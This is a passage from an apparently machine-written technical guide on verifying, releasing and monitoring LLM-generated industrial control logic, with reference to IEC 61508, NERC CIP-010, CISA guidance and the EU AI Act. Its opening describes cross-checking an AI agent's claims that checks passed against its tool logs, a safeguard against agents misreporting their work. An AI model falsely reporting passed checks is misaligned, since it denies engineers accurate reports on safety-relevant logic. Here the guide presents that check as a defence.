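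When the agent reports that a check passed, SemaPLC also compares that claim with the log of the tools the agent ran. If the log does not support the claim, the check counts as not done. The agent gets at most two repair attempts per check, and editing the code does not reset the count. If a check still fails or is inconclusive after the last attempt, the system reports the task as incomplete and lists what is unresolved so that a person can take over.

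Before delivery, SemaPLC checks that the delivered file has the same hash as the code that last compiled successfully. It also checks for leftover test addresses and for a record that the runtime tests took place. Those tests run on a separate copy that lets the software force inputs, so the hash links the delivered file directly to the compilation but only indirectly to the runtime tests. An engineer should run the final acceptance tests on the delivered file itself.

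A program's hash covers only that program. The transformer diagnosis also depends on the source model, the list that assigns readings to gases, any limits stored in a separate settings file and the version of n8n. For a PLC, the compiler, firmware and scan time matter too. The release record should include a hash for every file and a version number for everything else.

Harmless edits also change the hash. An exported n8n workflow includes each step's position on the screen, so moving a step produces a new hash even though the logic is the same. Repeating the automatic checks is still better than letting someone judge by eye that an edit was harmless, and the checks take little time for a workflow this small.

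### When the standard changes

Suppose a new edition of the transformer standard raises the highest ethylene/ethane threshold from 3 to 4. Only one number changes, but samples with an acetylene/ethylene ratio below 0.1 and an ethylene/ethane ratio of at least 3 and below 4 get new results:

| Methane/hydrogen ratio | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Overheating above 700 °C | Refer to an expert |
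| At least 0.1, below 1 | Overheating above 700 °C | Overheating below 150 °C |
| At least 1 | Overheating above 700 °C | Overheating, 300–700 °C |

The second row should make the specialist suspicious, because a sample with ratios of 0.05, 0.5 and 3.5 would go from the most severe overheating to the mildest. The new edition may also have changed the fault table, and someone may have overlooked that change. For the first row, the specialist has to decide whether "refer to an expert" is still the right result for codes 0-1-1, since the utility chose it when fewer samples had those codes.

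The engineer then works through the checks again:

| Check | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing to clauses | Yes, for the whole edition | Other rows and clause numbers may have changed |
| Reachability | Yes | An edit can cut off a branch |
| Equivalence | Yes | The old proof compared the old model with the old workflow |
| Boundary tests | Yes, with new cases | The old set has no values around 4 |
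| Replay of old reports | Yes | It shows which transformers would get a new diagnosis |
| Connection to the laboratory's system | No, if its files and settings are unchanged | The threshold does not affect how readings arrive |
| Review and sign-off | Yes | The old decision covers only version 1.4 |

For the boundary tests, the engineer should add 3.99, 4.00 and 4.01 to the ethylene/ethane values and keep the existing values around 3. This makes 9 × 9 × 12 = 972 cases, of which 27 have a different expected result under the new threshold. If the workflow still uses the old threshold, exactly those 27 fail. A language model that regenerates the workflow could well restore the old threshold of 3, since the older edition may be far more common in its training data.

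An equivalence check between the old and new workflows can also reveal side effects of an edit. The engineer excludes the samples that should change and uses the solver to search for any other difference, which would be a side effect.

If the logic operates equipment, the simulation and hardware tests need repeating too, because a new threshold changes when a valve or breaker moves. The replay of old reports also identifies transformers with open maintenance decisions that were based on the old threshold and should now be reconsidered.

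### Comparing approved logic with running logic

The program in the controller may not be the approved version. A technician may have changed a threshold to keep a plant running, someone may have restored an older program from a backup, or an intruder may have changed the logic. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory from five US agencies, warns of intruders whose tools can read and write controller programs. The agencies interpret the activity as preparation for disrupting critical infrastructure.

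Checks made before release cannot detect later changes. The agencies advise owners to look for changes to the controllers' logic, compare firmware versions with a protected "gold copy", and investigate configuration changes that have no work order. Owners can make this comparison because the release record identifies the version that should be running.

For a PLC, the engineer reads the program back from the controller and compares it with the approved one. The controller may hold only compiled code, so the engineer needs a compiled reference copy from the time of release. Some values can legitimately differ, such as setpoints that operators are allowed to adjust and the current values of counters. The record should list these values and their permitted ranges.

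An attacker can also compromise the computer that makes the comparison. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, hid its changes from engineers who read back the program of an infected controller. The utility should therefore keep the reference copy and its hash offline and make some comparisons from a separate, trusted computer.

Running logic that differs from the approved version counts as unapproved, even if the plant seems to be working well. The engineer should find out who changed it and why before restoring the approved version, because a technician may have corrected a real fault.

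### Functional-safety standards

Stricter rules apply to logic that performs a safety function, such as closing a valve before a tank overflows. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures, which have a definite cause and continue until someone changes the design, procedures or documentation. A wrong threshold is a systematic failure, so a second controller running the same program would apply it too, although it would protect against a broken circuit board in the first.

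IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and its third part covers software. IEC 61508-3 (2010) sets requirements for development tools according to what a mistake in the tool could do:

- **T1** tools, such as a text editor, produce nothing that can contribute to the executable program.
- **T2** tools test or verify the program. They can overlook a defect but cannot create one.
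- **T3** tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the executable program.

The standard is older than today's language models, but a model that writes PLC code fits the description of a T3 tool. The developer of a safety system needs evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or manual. Such evidence is hard to provide for a language model, because no manual defines which program it should write for a given requirement.

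If this evidence is missing, IEC 61508-3 requires effective measures to control failures caused by the tool's mistakes. Equivalence checks and property proofs on each generated program are good candidates, but the project's safety assessor must still agree that they are sufficient.

The solvers and model checkers are T2 tools, so the developer has to assess how much the project relies on them and how they could fail, as in the false proof about the stairwell light. If the language model uses the results of generated tests to repair code, a wrong expected result can lead it to add a defect to correct code, so an engineer should treat the whole repair loop as a T3 tool.

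IEC 61511 is the functional safety standard for the process industries, including refineries and chemical plants. Before anyone changes a safety system, the operator has to analyse the effect on functional safety and authorise the work. If the change could affect safety, the project returns to the earliest development stage it affects and repeats the work from there. For the new threshold, that stage is the specification.

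This approach is more selective than SemaPLC's rule because an engineer decides which evidence remains valid. It makes sense for expensive tests, such as operating every valve during a plant shutdown, provided the engineer records the reasons for each decision. For automatic checks, cancelling all earlier results is simpler and leaves less room for misjudgement.

None of these requirements was designed with language models in mind. According to ISO/IEC, established functional-safety standards do not address AI, and some prohibit it. TR 5469 covers using AI to design and develop safety functions, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is intended to set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, lists requirements for using AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", alongside the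 existing standards. The comment period for the committee draft of TS 22440's examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on April 11, 2026.

### Grid rules and the guidance from CISA

In North America, owners and operators of the more important grid control systems must follow CIP-010, NERC's standard on configuration changes. Version 4 requires them to keep a baseline for each covered system, listing its firmware or operating system, commercial and custom software, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise and document every change to the baseline, identify the security controls that the change could affect, and confirm afterwards that those controls still work.

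The highest category consists mainly of systems at large control centres. For these systems, the utility must also test changes before using them in production, where technically feasible, and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. NERC revises its standards, so a utility should check which version is in force.

CIP-010 is a cybersecurity standard, so a utility could follow it exactly and still install logic that trips the wrong breaker. It also applies only to certain systems, which NERC defines to cover equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. Protection logic for a major power line could easily qualify, but a workflow that reads a laboratory report on an oil sample taken days earlier probably does not.

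In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. This advice applies to models that make decisions during operation, so it does not rule out fixed logic that a model drafted and an engineer verified. If AI actively updates control logic, however, the agencies want points at which a person can intervene.

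Several of their other recommendations apply directly to generated logic:

- AI recommendations should go through the existing change-management process.
- Tests should start on dedicated test equipment and move to realistic non-production systems, including hardware-in-the-loop, before production.
- Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.
- Vendors should disclose the AI features in their products, and operators should control whether those features are on.
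- Logs should distinguish AI actions from those of people and ordinary software.

If AI agents have a separate identity in the logs, an engineer who finds an unexpected change can see whether an agent made it. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies point out that current AI standards are mostly for office IT rather than industrial equipment.

### Critical infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Annex III's list of these systems includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027.

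According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, an AI system can be a safety component because it is meant to perform a safety function or because its failure would endanger people or property. For critical infrastructure, however, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the category "a narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

Draft examples from the European Commission indicate which AI systems might count as safety components. They include an AI pressure sensor that monitors drinking water, but not a system that warns a grid control centre of likely outages, because that system is one precaution among several and the grid can operate safely without it. The Commission adds that a false warning causes no outage.

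The transformer workflow is comparable to the outage warning only if it does no more than advise a technician and other safeguards remain, such as relays that disconnect a faulty transformer. Those safeguards matter because the workflow's more dangerous error is wrongly reporting a transformer as normal. If the utility dropped its other inspections because of the workflow, the case for leaving it out of the high-risk category would be weaker.

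Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that human involvement, including having a person make the final decision, does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, and that Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in use, which includes understanding their limits, being aware of automation bias, overriding an output and stopping the system. Sign-off before release does not fulfil this duty, because Article 14 covers oversight while the system is running.

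A utility could also have a provider's duties without selling anything. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation can become the provider by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. It would then have to assess the system's conformity, prepare detailed technical documentation and register the system. According to the same article, the documentation is harder to compile after development. This is another reason to start the release record early.

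### Whether fixed logic is an AI system

All of this applies only if the generated logic is an "AI system". The language model that wrote it is probably one, but the controller runs a fixed program.

On the narrow reading, the program is not an AI system. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. The transformer workflow compares three ratios with fixed thresholds and looks up the result. An engineer could have written the same file by hand, and it would be strange if different legal duties applied to two identical files because an AI wrote one of them.

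The broad reading relies on Recital 12 in the Act's introduction, which excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". If a language model wrote the rules, people arguably did not define them alone. The recital refers to techniques that enable inference while someone is building a system, so a finished program may still be covered even if it contains no language model. It also includes logic-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge, and a fault tree contains such knowledge.

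The narrow reading seems stronger for the transformer workflow because a standards committee defined the thresholds, a named person decided the remaining cases, and the language model only translated the result. The trace from each rule to a clause or decision supports this. The broad reading would be more convincing if the model had chosen a threshold itself or derived rules from old measurements, and more so if an AI agent could rewrite the logic while the plant is running.

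Other documents use the term "AI" differently. CISA and its partners count ladder-logic routines as AI that does not involve machine learning, which would include programs that engineers wrote by hand decades ago. But their guidance concentrates on machine learning and language models, and it does not affect the meaning of the EU Act.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) will not settle the question either, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The answer may make little practical difference for a workflow that only advises a technician, since it is probably not a safety component on either reading. For generated logic that shuts off a water main when the pressure is too high, the answer could determine whether the utility has a provider's duties from December 2027. A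 utility planning such logic should get legal advice before development starts.
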